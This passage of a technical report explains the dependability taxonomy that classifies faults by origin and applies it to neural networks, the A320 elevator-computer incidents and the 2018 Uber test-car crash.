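# Classifying faults in safety-critical systems by source, and applying the classification to neural networks

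## How dependability engineering sorts faults by origin

Dependability engineering is the branch of computer engineering concerned with whether people can justifiably trust a computing system to do its job. It began with the first electronic computers of the late 1940s and the 1950s, whose parts were so unreliable that engineers ran two units and compared their outputs, or ran three and took a majority vote. It now covers software and human operators as well as hardware, and sabotage as well as accidents. One of its basic tools is a classification of faults by where they come from. A fault is, roughly, the thing that went wrong first.

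Sorting faults by origin matters because a defence against one kind of fault can be useless against another. Two identical computers protect an aircraft against a worn-out chip, since the same chip seldom wears out in both at once. They don't protect it against a programming mistake, because both run the same program and will fail on the same input. To guard against that, designers need two programs written separately by different people. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, 2001) quotes an early form of this idea from an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine. In it, Dionysius Lardner recommended giving the same computation to separate computers (the word then meant people) and thought the check stronger still if they used different methods.

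Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) gave the classification its best-known form in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They use "fault" in a narrower sense than in everyday speech, so their definitions have to come first.

### Fault, error and failure

In dependability engineering, a system is anything that interacts with other things, such as a chip, a program, a car, or a hospital ward with its staff. The things it interacts with are its environment, and the boundary is where the two meet. Each component of a system is also a system, and can be divided further until nobody can make out more structure or needs to. An investigator therefore has some choice about where to draw the boundary. It may go around a car's camera, the whole car, or the car and its driver, and the same fault can be outside one of these boundaries and inside another.

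The service of a system is its behaviour as its users perceive it, where a user can be a person or another machine. Service is correct when it does what the system is for. Three definitions build on this:

- A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service.
- An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
- A fault is the adjudged or hypothesised cause of an error.

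An imaginary infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a rate the nurse keys in. Because of a programming mistake, it stores only the last two digits of the rate. For months, nurses enter 40, 60 or 85 millilitres an hour and the pump works correctly. The fault is present but dormant. Then a nurse enters 120, and the pump stores 20. The fault is now active, and the wrong number in memory is the error. The error has not yet affected the patient. If the pump compares the stored rate with the keyed rate before it starts the motor, it can sound an alarm instead of delivering the drug at the wrong rate. If it has no such check, the motor runs at 20 millilitres an hour, the drug arrives too slowly, and the pump has failed.

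Many errors never cause a failure, and Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons. The system may have redundancy, planned or unplanned, that catches the error, like the check on the stored rate. Or the incorrect part of the state may never affect what the system does. If the nurse changes her mind and types 90 before pressing start, the new entry replaces the 20.

The chain also extends beyond the pump in both directions. The pump's failure is a fault in the ward that contains it, and may lead to a failure to treat the patient. In the other direction, the programmer's slip was itself a small failure. In their 2001 report, Avižienis and his two colleagues describe such a case, in which a programmer's error leads to a failure to write the correct instruction and leaves a dormant fault in the program. One could go on to ask why the programmer slipped, and then why the firm had set so tight a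 deadline. Avižienis and his colleagues anticipated this regress and wrote that fault is a concept that "serves to stop recursion".

A fault is defined as the "adjudged or hypothesised" cause of an error because somebody has to decide where to stop tracing causes, and different people have reasons to stop in different places. The engineer who repairs the pump will name the faulty line of code. The head of development may name the test plan, which had no three-digit rates in it. A regulator may name the deadline. They can agree on every event and still name three different faults, so saying "the fault was X" always involves some judgement about which cause to call the fault.

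Identifying a failure also takes judgement. The 2004 definition measures service against what the system is for, and a written specification can be wrong about that. Suppose the pump's specification had said that rates have two digits. The program would then comply with it, but the patient would still get too little of the drug. The pump would still have failed, because of a fault in the specification. People may recognise such a failure only afterwards, by its consequences, and Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

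Other engineering documents use the same three words differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that their definitions vary across standards and fields, and adopts those of ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a standard vocabulary for software engineering. In that vocabulary, an error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. The error therefore comes before the fault, whereas in the 2004 paper it comes after. Both sequences begin with the programmer's mistake, but readers have to check which one a writer means. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) takes its definitions from Laprie and warns that aviation's own safety-assessment documents may differ.

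Still, Laprie's version is the closest thing to a shared vocabulary. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) called it the most widespread and accepted formal definition of the terms. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps and uses other software along the way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines a fault as a "candidate cause" of an error, which is plainer wording but still treats identifying a fault as a matter of judgement.

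### How the scheme came about

The vocabulary took more than twenty years to settle. In 1980 the fault-tolerant computing committee of the IEEE Computer Society and a working group of the International Federation for Information Processing set up a joint committee on fundamental concepts and terminology. The problem its members faced was that specialists in different parts of the field used the same words for different things. In 1985 Laprie synthesized seven position papers from a 1982 conference session. The 2004 paper developed directly from that synthesis, but its classification is much more detailed.

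Laprie's *Dependability* (1992) then set out the definitions at book length, in English with French, German, Italian and Japanese translations. Its main novelty was to include security. It listed malicious faults, such as a hacker's intrusion, alongside accidental ones, such as a broken wire, when engineers had thought mostly about wear and mistakes. Later work added faults that people commit on purpose without meaning harm, such as a designer leaving out a safeguard to save money.

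The 2001 report by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell sorted faults by six criteria, which their 2004 paper with Carl Landwehr expanded to eight. They stressed the addition of capability, which separates accidents from incompetence. They argued that some very harmful mistakes come from people or organisations that lack the competence for the job they have taken on, and that a complete classification should make this explicit. Their example is the Advanced Automation System, which was meant to replace the air traffic control computers of the United States but collapsed, wasting $1.5 billion.

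### Eight viewpoints and 31 classes

The eight criteria are called viewpoints. Each is a question with two possible answers, and each answer is a class of faults. The table slightly rewords the definitions of all sixteen classes from *Threats to dependability*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Pisa. The last column classifies the faulty line in the infusion pump.

| Viewpoint | Question | The two classes | The pump's faulty line |
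|---|---|---|---|
| Phase | When did the fault arise? | Development (while people build or modify the system); operational (during use) | Development |
| Boundary | On which side of the system boundary did it originate? | Internal; external | Internal |
| Cause | Did a human take part? | Natural (natural phenomena alone); human-made | Human-made |
| Dimension | What does it originate in or affect? | Hardware; software (programs or data) | Software |
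| Objective | Did someone mean to cause harm? | Malicious; nonmalicious | Nonmalicious |
| Intent | Did the person know what they were doing? | Deliberate (a harmful decision); nondeliberate (a mistake without awareness) | Nondeliberate |
| Capability | Did the people involved have the necessary competence? | Accidental (inadvertent); incompetence | Accidental |
| Persistence | Does the fault last? | Permanent; transient | Permanent |

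Some of these categories are broader than their names suggest. Development includes maintenance, which covers every modification after release, so a bad software update to a car already on the road introduces a development fault. "Software" includes data, and "human-made" includes omissions, such as an operator failing to act. Objective and intent are separate, so a deliberate fault need not be malicious. For example, a manufacturer may deliberately leave out an upper limit on the pump's rate because nurses find the warnings a nuisance. The decision may turn out to be a bad one, but nobody wanted to hurt a patient.

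Development, external, natural, software and malicious faults are overlapping categories, because each name refers to a different attribute in the table. "Development" refers to phase, "external" to the system boundary, "natural" to cause, "software" to dimension and "malicious" to objective. Every fault is classified by all five attributes, so several of these names can apply to the same fault. The pump's faulty line, for example, is both a development fault and a software fault.

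The name "software" is also less about origin than the other four. After 2004, Laprie, who helped create the scheme, regrouped its viewpoints into faults by origin and faults by manifestation in a set of slides, *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*. He put phase, boundary, cause, intent and capability under origin, and made malicious and nonmalicious the two values of intent. He put dimension under manifestation, along with persistence, and gave dimension a third value, "system faults".

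Eight two-way questions allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but most of them make no sense. Natural faults involve no human objective, intention or competence, so three of the questions don't apply to them. Avižienis and colleagues also drop the questions about intent and capability for malicious faults, because someone who sets out to do harm is neither making a mistake nor failing through incompetence. Development faults appear only as permanent ones, since a mistake in a program stays there until somebody removes it. After leaving out such combinations, they list 31 combined classes.

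The taxonomy lists these as the likely combinations and leaves room for more. The count depends partly on judgment. Nonmalicious faults that humans cause during use could vary in intent, capability and persistence, which gives eight possibilities each for hardware and software, but the list includes only six for each.

The 31 classes fall into three partly overlapping groups. Development faults are those that arise during development (classes 1 to 11), physical faults are those that affect hardware (6 to 23), and interaction faults are the external ones (14 to 31). Interaction faults all arise during use, so none is also a development fault. A defect from the chip factory is both a development fault and a physical fault, and a cosmic ray that strikes a memory chip is both a physical fault and an interaction fault.

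### Vulnerabilities

An external fault can harm a system only if an internal fault lets it, and Avižienis and colleagues call that internal fault a vulnerability. If a nurse means to enter 120 on a pump and types 1200, the error is external to the pump. It does harm only because the pump accepts a rate of 1200, so the missing limit is a vulnerability. The term comes from computer security, where it usually means a flaw that a hacker exploits, but Avižienis and colleagues use it more broadly. They compare a break-in through a software flaw with radiation that gets through because a device lacks shielding, and they count the missing shield as a vulnerability too.

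The 2004 paper is not quite consistent about whether an external fault needs a prior vulnerability to cause an error. In one passage the vulnerability is necessary, while in another interaction faults only "usually" need one. Either way, an investigator who finds an external fault has good reason to look for a second fault inside the system. The internal fault is often easier to fix. For example, a programmer can limit the values a nurse can enter, but nobody can stop nurses from mistyping.

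*Dependability and its Threats*, a set of congress slides by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, gives rough figures for failures from nonmalicious faults. In computer systems such as back-end servers and telephone switches, development faults accounted for about 60 per cent of these failures and human interaction faults for about 20. In larger controlled systems such as commercial airliners and the telephone network, human interaction faults ranked first with 40 to 50 per cent, and development faults accounted for only 15 to 20. But a note under the table adds that closer analysis can often trace the human interaction faults back to development faults. The ranking therefore depends on where the analyst stops tracing causes, which is the same problem as with the pump. The figures are also some two decades old.

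### Eleven combinations of five names

For the five names alone, the 31 classes are finer than necessary. Classes 1 to 4, for instance, differ only in intent and capability; all four are nonmalicious human-made software faults from development. Merging the classes that agree on phase, boundary, cause, dimension and objective leaves eleven combinations. Avižienis and colleagues do not supply this figure. It is the author's own count from their class numbers:

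| Classes | Phase | Boundary | Cause | Dimension | Objective | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Development | Internal | Human-made | Software | Nonmalicious | An ordinary bug |
| 5 | Development | Internal | Human-made | Software | Malicious | A logic bomb that a programmer hides in the code |
| 6 | Development | Internal | Human-made | Hardware | Malicious | A trapdoor built into a chip |
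| 7–10 | Development | Internal | Human-made | Hardware | Nonmalicious | A design mistake in a processor |
| 11 | Development | Internal | Natural | Hardware | Nonmalicious | A production defect |
| 12–13 | Operational | Internal | Natural | Hardware | Nonmalicious | Wear |
| 14–15 | Operational | External | Natural | Hardware | Nonmalicious | A cosmic ray |
| 16–21 | Operational | External | Human-made | Hardware | Nonmalicious | A cleaner who damages a cable |
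| 22–23 | Operational | External | Human-made | Hardware | Malicious | An attacker who heats a memory chip with a hairdryer |
| 24–25 | Operational | External | Human-made | Software | Malicious | A virus, or an attack through a software flaw |
| 26–31 | Operational | External | Human-made | Software | Nonmalicious | A wrong setting or a typing mistake |

The published matrix of the 31 classes confirms the count. In the version on the slides of Avizienis and colleagues, the row for objective has eleven cells, one for each line of the table. The 2004 paper says that natural faults cannot be classified by objective, but both its list of nonmalicious faults and the matrix include the natural ones, classes 11 to 15. The table follows the list and treats natural faults as nonmalicious. Leaving their objective blank would still give eleven lines.

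Counting every combination and removing those the scheme excludes gives the same result. Five two-way questions allow 32 combinations. The scheme treats every development fault as internal, presumably because whatever the builders put into a system is inside it by the time anyone uses it. This removes the eight combinations of "development" with "external" and leaves 24, eight for each remaining pairing of phase and boundary (development and internal, operational and internal, operational and external). Four of the eight combinations in each pairing are for natural faults, but a natural fault is always a hardware fault and never malicious, so only one of those four is possible. This removes nine more and leaves 15. Finally, a human-made fault that arises during use always comes from outside, from an operator, a user or an intruder, which removes another four and leaves 11.

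Every row of the table has at least one of the five names and at most three. The logic bomb is a development, software and malicious fault, and the virus is an external, software and malicious fault. Only three pairs of names never occur together: development and external, natural and software, and natural and malicious. These exclusions follow from the definitions and the choice of the 31 classes, so they could change if either did. Some neural network faults have combinations that the list leaves out.

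### What a neural network is

The logic of an ordinary program is in the instructions and branches that a programmer wrote. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) contrasts this with a neural network, whose logic is in its weights, often millions of numbers. The network receives a picture as a list of pixel brightness values. The first layer multiplies these values by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces the output, such as a score for "stop sign" and a score for "yield sign".

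Developers collect training data, typically examples paired with the right answers, and a training program gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on those examples come close to the answers. Running the trained network on new inputs is called inference. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) notes that developers usually train a network once but run inference repeatedly after deployment, and concludes that random hardware faults are much more likely to occur during inference.

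The phases of the 2004 scheme apply to neural networks without much trouble. Training belongs to development and inference to use. A wrong label in the training data is therefore a development fault, while a cosmic ray that changes a weight in a moving car's memory is an operational fault. Retraining a network that is already in service is maintenance, which the scheme counts as development.

A network's abilities depend heavily on its training data. If the developers of a pedestrian detector collected all their pictures in summer, nobody can be sure how it will behave when pedestrians wear thick coats. Engineers call such a difference between training data and the data a network meets in use a distribution shift. They also define an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a system is designed to work, such as motorways in daylight without snow. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning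 Safety* (2021) says a highly dependable model should withstand natural distribution shifts within its ODD. If the detector's ODD includes winter, its developers should have prepared it for thick coats. If it does not, the decision to use the detector in winter is in question.

The harder problem is to say what correct service is. For the pump it is easy: the motor should run at the rate the nurse entered. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that in machine learning the training data take the place of a detailed specification, and that writing down the correct output for every possible input is feasible only for trivial applications. Nobody can define "pedestrian" pixel by pixel. Burton therefore states the safety requirement as a contract:

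for every input i: if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds.

Here M(i) is the system's output for input i. A stands for the assumptions about the operating conditions, and G for the guarantees that the output must meet, for instance that the system detects any pedestrian within a certain distance. Since no one can check every possible input, he weakens the contract to a probability:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC.

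The probability weights each input by how often it occurs within the ODD, and AC is the lowest acceptable probability. If AC is 0.999, up to one output in a thousand may break its guarantee. Burton adds that nobody knows the exact input frequencies in a setting as complex as road traffic, so any failure rate engineers measure only approximates the real one.

Under the weaker contract, a network can misread a stop sign and still meet its requirement, as long as it does so rarely enough. Researchers dispute whether such a mistake points to a fault at all. This report uses a convention suggested by the 2004 definitions, which treats a wrong output as a failure of the network and an error in the larger system, and its cause still has to be found.

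Avižienis and colleagues write that when an error reaches a component's output, that component has failed, but the error remains internal to the system as a whole. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) adopts their definition of failure and counts an AI service that generates semantically incorrect text as an example. Burton's model has the same structure one level up. A wrong output from the network is an error, and a safety-related failure follows only if later processing steps do not compensate for it well enough to prevent an unsafe action. If a car's network misses a pedestrian in a single video frame, for example, the error may cause no failure because the software that tracks objects from frame to frame fills the gap.

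The same event can also be classified differently depending on where the system boundary is drawn. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) studies language models that call outside tools through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, and treats a tool server's failure as a fault external to the caller. By the same reasoning, a network's failure to detect a pedestrian is an external fault for the braking software that relies on its output. All these descriptions are compatible, provided the writer says which system they refer to.

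Different faults can cause the same wrong output. A neural network may read a stop sign as a yield sign because the training pictures contained too few stop signs at dusk, because a particle flipped a bit in a processor, because the surrounding software passed it a corrupted image, or because someone put a sticker on the sign. Each of these faults belongs to a different line of the table.

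## A natural fault and a software fault in the Airbus A320 flight computers

Investigators often have to choose between several possible causes, or conclude that two of them acted together. A 2025 aircraft incident is a useful first case because the computers involved run conventional programs, without the added complexity of a neural network.

### JetBlue flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320, was flying from Cancún to Newark. It was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather when its nose suddenly dropped and it lost about 100 feet. Of the 124 people on board, 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa, Florida. This account comes from the preliminary report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232,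 N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The nose-down movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to preliminary data in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigator, BEA.

The suspected component was the elevator aileron computer, or ELAC. Each A320 has two ELACs, which send commands to the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose.

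On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". In an alert to airlines the same day, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), Airbus reported that one version of the computer, the ELAC B, was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command, far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

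The alert told airlines to go back to an earlier software version, L103+, before the next flight. Depending on the aircraft, mechanics either loaded the older software or swapped both computers for units that already had it. Airbus estimated that this would take three hours of labour. EASA (2025), the European Union's aviation safety agency, made the change compulsory with an emergency directive that took effect on 29 November. Airbus (2025) reported that by 1 December fewer than 100 of around 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the work. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of the affected aircraft were on the United States register.

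FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes L104 as an update designed to protect against loss of control in flight. Airlines that went back to L103+ presumably gave up some of that protection.

### How a particle disturbs a computer

A memory chip stores each bit (a 0 or a 1) as a small electrical state, such as the presence or absence of charge. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space that produce showers of other particles, including neutrons, when they hit the upper atmosphere. An aircraft at cruising altitude has little air above it to absorb these particles. If one strikes an atom in the chip, it can release enough charge to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Particles from a solar eruption can do the same. Engineers call this a single event upset, or a bit flip. It does no lasting damage to the chip, and the wrong value remains only until the program overwrites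 it.

The effect depends on which bit flips. Suppose a computer stores the number 3 in eight bits, as 00000011. If the last bit flips, the number becomes 2, which may make no practical difference. If the second bit from the left flips, the number becomes 67, because that bit is worth 64, and a change that large could be dangerous in an elevator command. A bit flip can also change a weight in a neural network.

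Bit flips are probably not rare. *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, reports that radiation at cruising altitude rose to nearly ten times its normal level during a solar storm on 11 November 2025. It cites an estimate of about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory at the storm's peak. At that rate, a computer with one megabyte of memory would have a flip about every 17 hours. If flips are proportional to radiation, the same computer would have one about every 170 hours of flying under normal conditions. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that flips happen routinely across the thousands of aircraft in the air, so designers have to expect them.

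Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, draws on his own avionics work to describe several defences against bit flips. Radiation-hardened chips are bigger, heavier and slower and use more power, and airliners don't use them. Airliners typically use memory that stores extra bits with each value so that the hardware can detect and correct a flip, but this leaves the processor's registers and cache unprotected. The main defence is therefore redundancy, such as three computers that vote on each result.

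Software can add another layer of protection. On the landing gear system of the Airbus A380, Daniels and his colleagues kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted. The number 3 would be stored twice as 00000011 and once as 11111100. If a particle changed one copy, the program could detect that it was inconsistent with the other two and restore it. The program also counted these corruptions.

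### Classifying the two faults

If the radiation explanation is right, the flipped bit was an error inside the ELAC, and the wrong elevator command was the ELAC's failure. For the aircraft as a whole, that command was in turn a fault, and the sudden descent was the failure. At least two faults lie behind the flipped bit's effect on the elevators, and they differ on four of the five viewpoints:

| Viewpoint | Particle strike | ELAC software L104 |
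|---|---|---|
| Phase | Operational | Development |
| Boundary | External | Internal |
| Cause | Natural | Human-made |
| Dimension | Hardware | Software |
| Objective | Nonmalicious | Nonmalicious |

The strike is classified as a hardware fault because the particle acts on the memory cell, which is hardware. The corrupted data that Airbus spoke of counts as software, but it is the error that results from the strike. The entry for L104 is "development", even though the aircraft had been in service for years, because L104 was an update and updates count as development.

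The software fault is the vulnerability without which the particle strike could not have done harm. The best evidence for this is the statement in Airbus's alert that no earlier software version for the ELAC B has the problem. Aircraft with those versions use the same type of computer and fly through the same radiation, but a flipped bit in one of their computers should not move the elevators in this way. The difference therefore lies in how L104 handles, or fails to handle, a flipped bit.

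Exactly what L104 lacked is not public. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, could easily see how software can make a computer more resilient to particle strikes, but found it much harder to see how new software could make one more susceptible, except by leaving out protective code that the previous version had. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function whose results the other computers did not cross-check, and that its software lacked protection such as triple copies, but he says this is a guess. If he is right, the new function did not benefit from the aircraft's redundant computers.

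Whether the vulnerability belongs to the software alone is also debatable. Airbus located it in "the ELAC B hardware fitted with software L104", and said that another version of the computer, the ELAC E, is not affected with any of its software. An airline could presumably remove the vulnerability by changing the hardware instead. Calling it a software fault is reasonable because the software had changed and changing it back was the quickest fix. But someone else could put "hardware" in the last column of the table, on the grounds that the ELAC B tolerates bit flips less well than it should.

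Thales, which makes the ELAC, told Reuters that it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question (Hepher, 2025, *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*). None of the five viewpoints identifies the firm responsible for a fault, since "human-made" doesn't specify which people or which firm.

The remedy dealt only with the vulnerability. Airlines can't keep cosmic rays away from their aircraft, but they could replace L104 in an afternoon, without knowing for certain what had happened on flight 1230. The remedy is therefore weak evidence about the cause. Going back to L103+ would have worked just as well if some other disturbance had set off the same weakness in L104. A period without further incidents would not establish the cause either, since Airbus's alert describes only one event in a fleet of thousands.

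### A particle that nobody observed

Space-weather specialists soon objected to Airbus's explanation because the sun had been quiet on 30 October. Clive Dyer of the University of Surrey, who has studied radiation and aircraft electronics for decades, told Space.com that solar radiation that day was far below the level that could affect aircraft. In *Struck by a cosmic ray*, he suggests that a cosmic ray from a distant exploding star may have hit the computer instead. SIDC agrees that a cosmic ray is more plausible, since no burst of solar protons occurred in late October. The big storm of 11 November came too late to cause the incident.

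The objection is convincing about the sun, but it weakens Airbus's case less than it might seem to. Airbus wrote that solar radiation "may" corrupt data, which could be true whatever the space weather was on a particular day. A particle from another star can flip a bit just as one from the sun can, and it exposes the same vulnerability. The classification is also the same, because both particles are natural, external faults that strike hardware during use. The distinction matters more to airlines, which could respond to a solar storm by watching forecasts and changing routes, whereas a stray cosmic ray can arrive on any flight.

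Nobody has publicly shown that any particle hit the ELAC. Airbus reached its explanation by elimination. SIDC reports that the company tested several scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft computers and hydraulics, and ruled out all of them except a radiation upset. This is respectable evidence, but it depends on whether the list of scenarios was complete. Daniels noted in May 2026 that Airbus had released no further information, so outsiders cannot check this. Direct evidence may never turn up, because a flipped bit leaves no trace once the program overwrites it, unless the computer kept a record, as the A380's landing gear system did.

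The NTSB's preliminary report of January 2026 mentions a concern about the design of the ELAC software as a "possible contributing factor". EASA's *Flight Controls* (2026), the directive that replaced the emergency one in July 2026, uses the same phrase about a malfunction of the ELAC and keeps the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft. Neither document mentions radiation. According to BEA's notice, the descent probably happened while control was passing from one ELAC to the other, which the radiation theory will have to account for. The switch could have been a result of the disturbance or part of its cause.

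The particle strike is therefore a hypothesised cause under the 2004 definition. The software vulnerability is better established because Airbus could examine the software, but its role on flight 1230 is still inferred.

### Qantas flight 72

Researchers quoted in University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025) call the JetBlue incident "uncannily similar" to one on 7 October 2008, when an Airbus A330 flying as Qantas flight 72 twice pitched nose-down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. A full investigation of the 2008 incident identified only part of the cause.

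The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published its final report in December 2011. As SIDC summarises it, one of the aircraft's three air data units sent false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Too large an angle makes a wing stall. The flight control computers had a filter for such spikes, but two about 1.2 seconds apart could get past it. The computers then acted as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down.

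The ATSB could explain the filter's weakness in detail, but it could not establish why the air data unit had sent the spikes. It lacked the evidence to decide whether a particle strike was responsible. An analyst can classify the filter's weakness on all five viewpoints, with the same answers as for L104, but has to leave several answers blank for the original trigger. A particle strike would make the trigger external and natural, while a hidden defect in the unit would make it internal and perhaps human-made.

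SIDC attributes the Qantas incident to internal software and hardware problems and the JetBlue incident to external radiation. The evidence doesn't support so sharp a contrast, because the trigger of the Qantas incident is unknown and no one observed the radiation blamed for the JetBlue one. In both cases, investigators identified a weakness in the software and Airbus acted on it. After the Qantas incident, Airbus redesigned how the flight control computers process angle-of-attack data, so that similar spikes would no longer push the nose down, whatever had caused them.

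## Development faults in the 2018 Uber test-car crash

Investigators could not observe what triggered the two Airbus incidents. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, the car recorded what its software computed, down to tenths of a second, and a camera recorded the person at the wheel, so the events are well established. It is harder to decide which of those events, and which earlier decisions, to call faults.

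At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 driving itself along a test route struck a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an automated driving system that was still under development, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The figures below come from the final accident report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

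### From detection to impact

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or, if it could not identify the object, "other". It then predicted the object's path from a goal, which depended on the class, and from a tracking history, the series of places where the sensors had already detected the object. For example, the software assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object in the class "other" and treated it as standing still. If an object's class changed, the software ignored its tracking history and started a new one.

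| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
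| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking from the car's left to its right, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Almost every time her class changed, the software treated her as a new object with no movement history and predicted that she would stay where she was. When a class lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software assumed that she had the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle, which is to travel along a lane. It therefore predicted that she would move up the neighbouring lane rather than across the car's path.

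At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her to the right. She was walking in that direction, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked. The situation now met the software's definition of an emergency, which was that avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) of more than 5 metres per second cubed.

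In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software could check whether the hazard was real, or the operator could take over, although she received no alert. If braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

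In Tempe, the one-second delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the alert sounded. Until then, the car had slowed only because it was due to turn right at the next intersection. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

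### Classifying the faults

The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The software apparently did what Uber had designed it to do, so most of the faults are in the design. All the faults in the table are human-made and nonmalicious.

| Fault | Phase | Boundary | Dimension | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk | Development | Internal | Software | Unclear |
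| Tracking history ignored after a change of class | Development | Internal | Software | Unclear |
| Hard braking suppressed | Development | Internal | Software | Deliberate |
| Volvo's emergency braking disabled | Development | Internal | Software, presumably | Deliberate |
| Weak safety management | Both | Internal to the test programme | Neither | Mixed |
| Inattentive operator | Operational | External | Software, if either | Deliberate |

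The missing provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk is a specification fault, like the two-digit limit on rates in the infusion pump's specification. Avižienis and colleagues divide specification faults into omissions and commissions, and count unwarranted assumptions as commissions. The missing provision is an omission if Uber's engineers forgot about jaywalkers, and a commission if they assumed that pedestrians use crosswalks. The company knew about jaywalkers. It trained its operators to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

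Uber introduced action suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for hazards that did not exist. The fear was reasonable, because other vehicles rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times between September 2016 and March 2018, and needless hard braking would presumably have caused more such collisions.

When the software registered the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the woman at under 20 mph instead of 39. But the jerk limit meant that braking took more than a second to reach that level, so even without the suppression, the impact speed would have been somewhere between 30 and 35 mph. The jerk limit therefore mattered about as much as the suppression, though it gets less attention.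 After the crash, Uber removed the suppression and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. In simulations Volvo ran afterwards, its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software registered an emergency. The car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Slowing the car slightly can be enough to avoid a collision because it gives the pedestrian time to walk clear.

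Volvo's result is probably somewhat optimistic, since the simulations assumed ideal sensors. Its system was also designed to protect pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, and the Uber car was going slightly faster. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the situation on a closed course with a moving dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

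The operator's inattention is an interaction fault, external to the driving system and caused by a human during use. It is hard to place on the dimension viewpoint because the fault was her failure to give any command. If the system is instead defined as the car together with its operator, her inattention becomes an internal, human-made fault that arises during use, a combination that the 31 classes do not include.

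The 2004 taxonomy might also count the pedestrian's crossing as an external, human-made fault. The NTSB lists it as a contributing factor and notes that she had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. When designing a car, though, it makes more sense to treat jaywalking as an ordinary operating condition. Uber had chosen to test on city streets at up to 45 mph, by day and night, and people cross such streets outside crosswalks.

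### Deliberate faults and organisational incompetence

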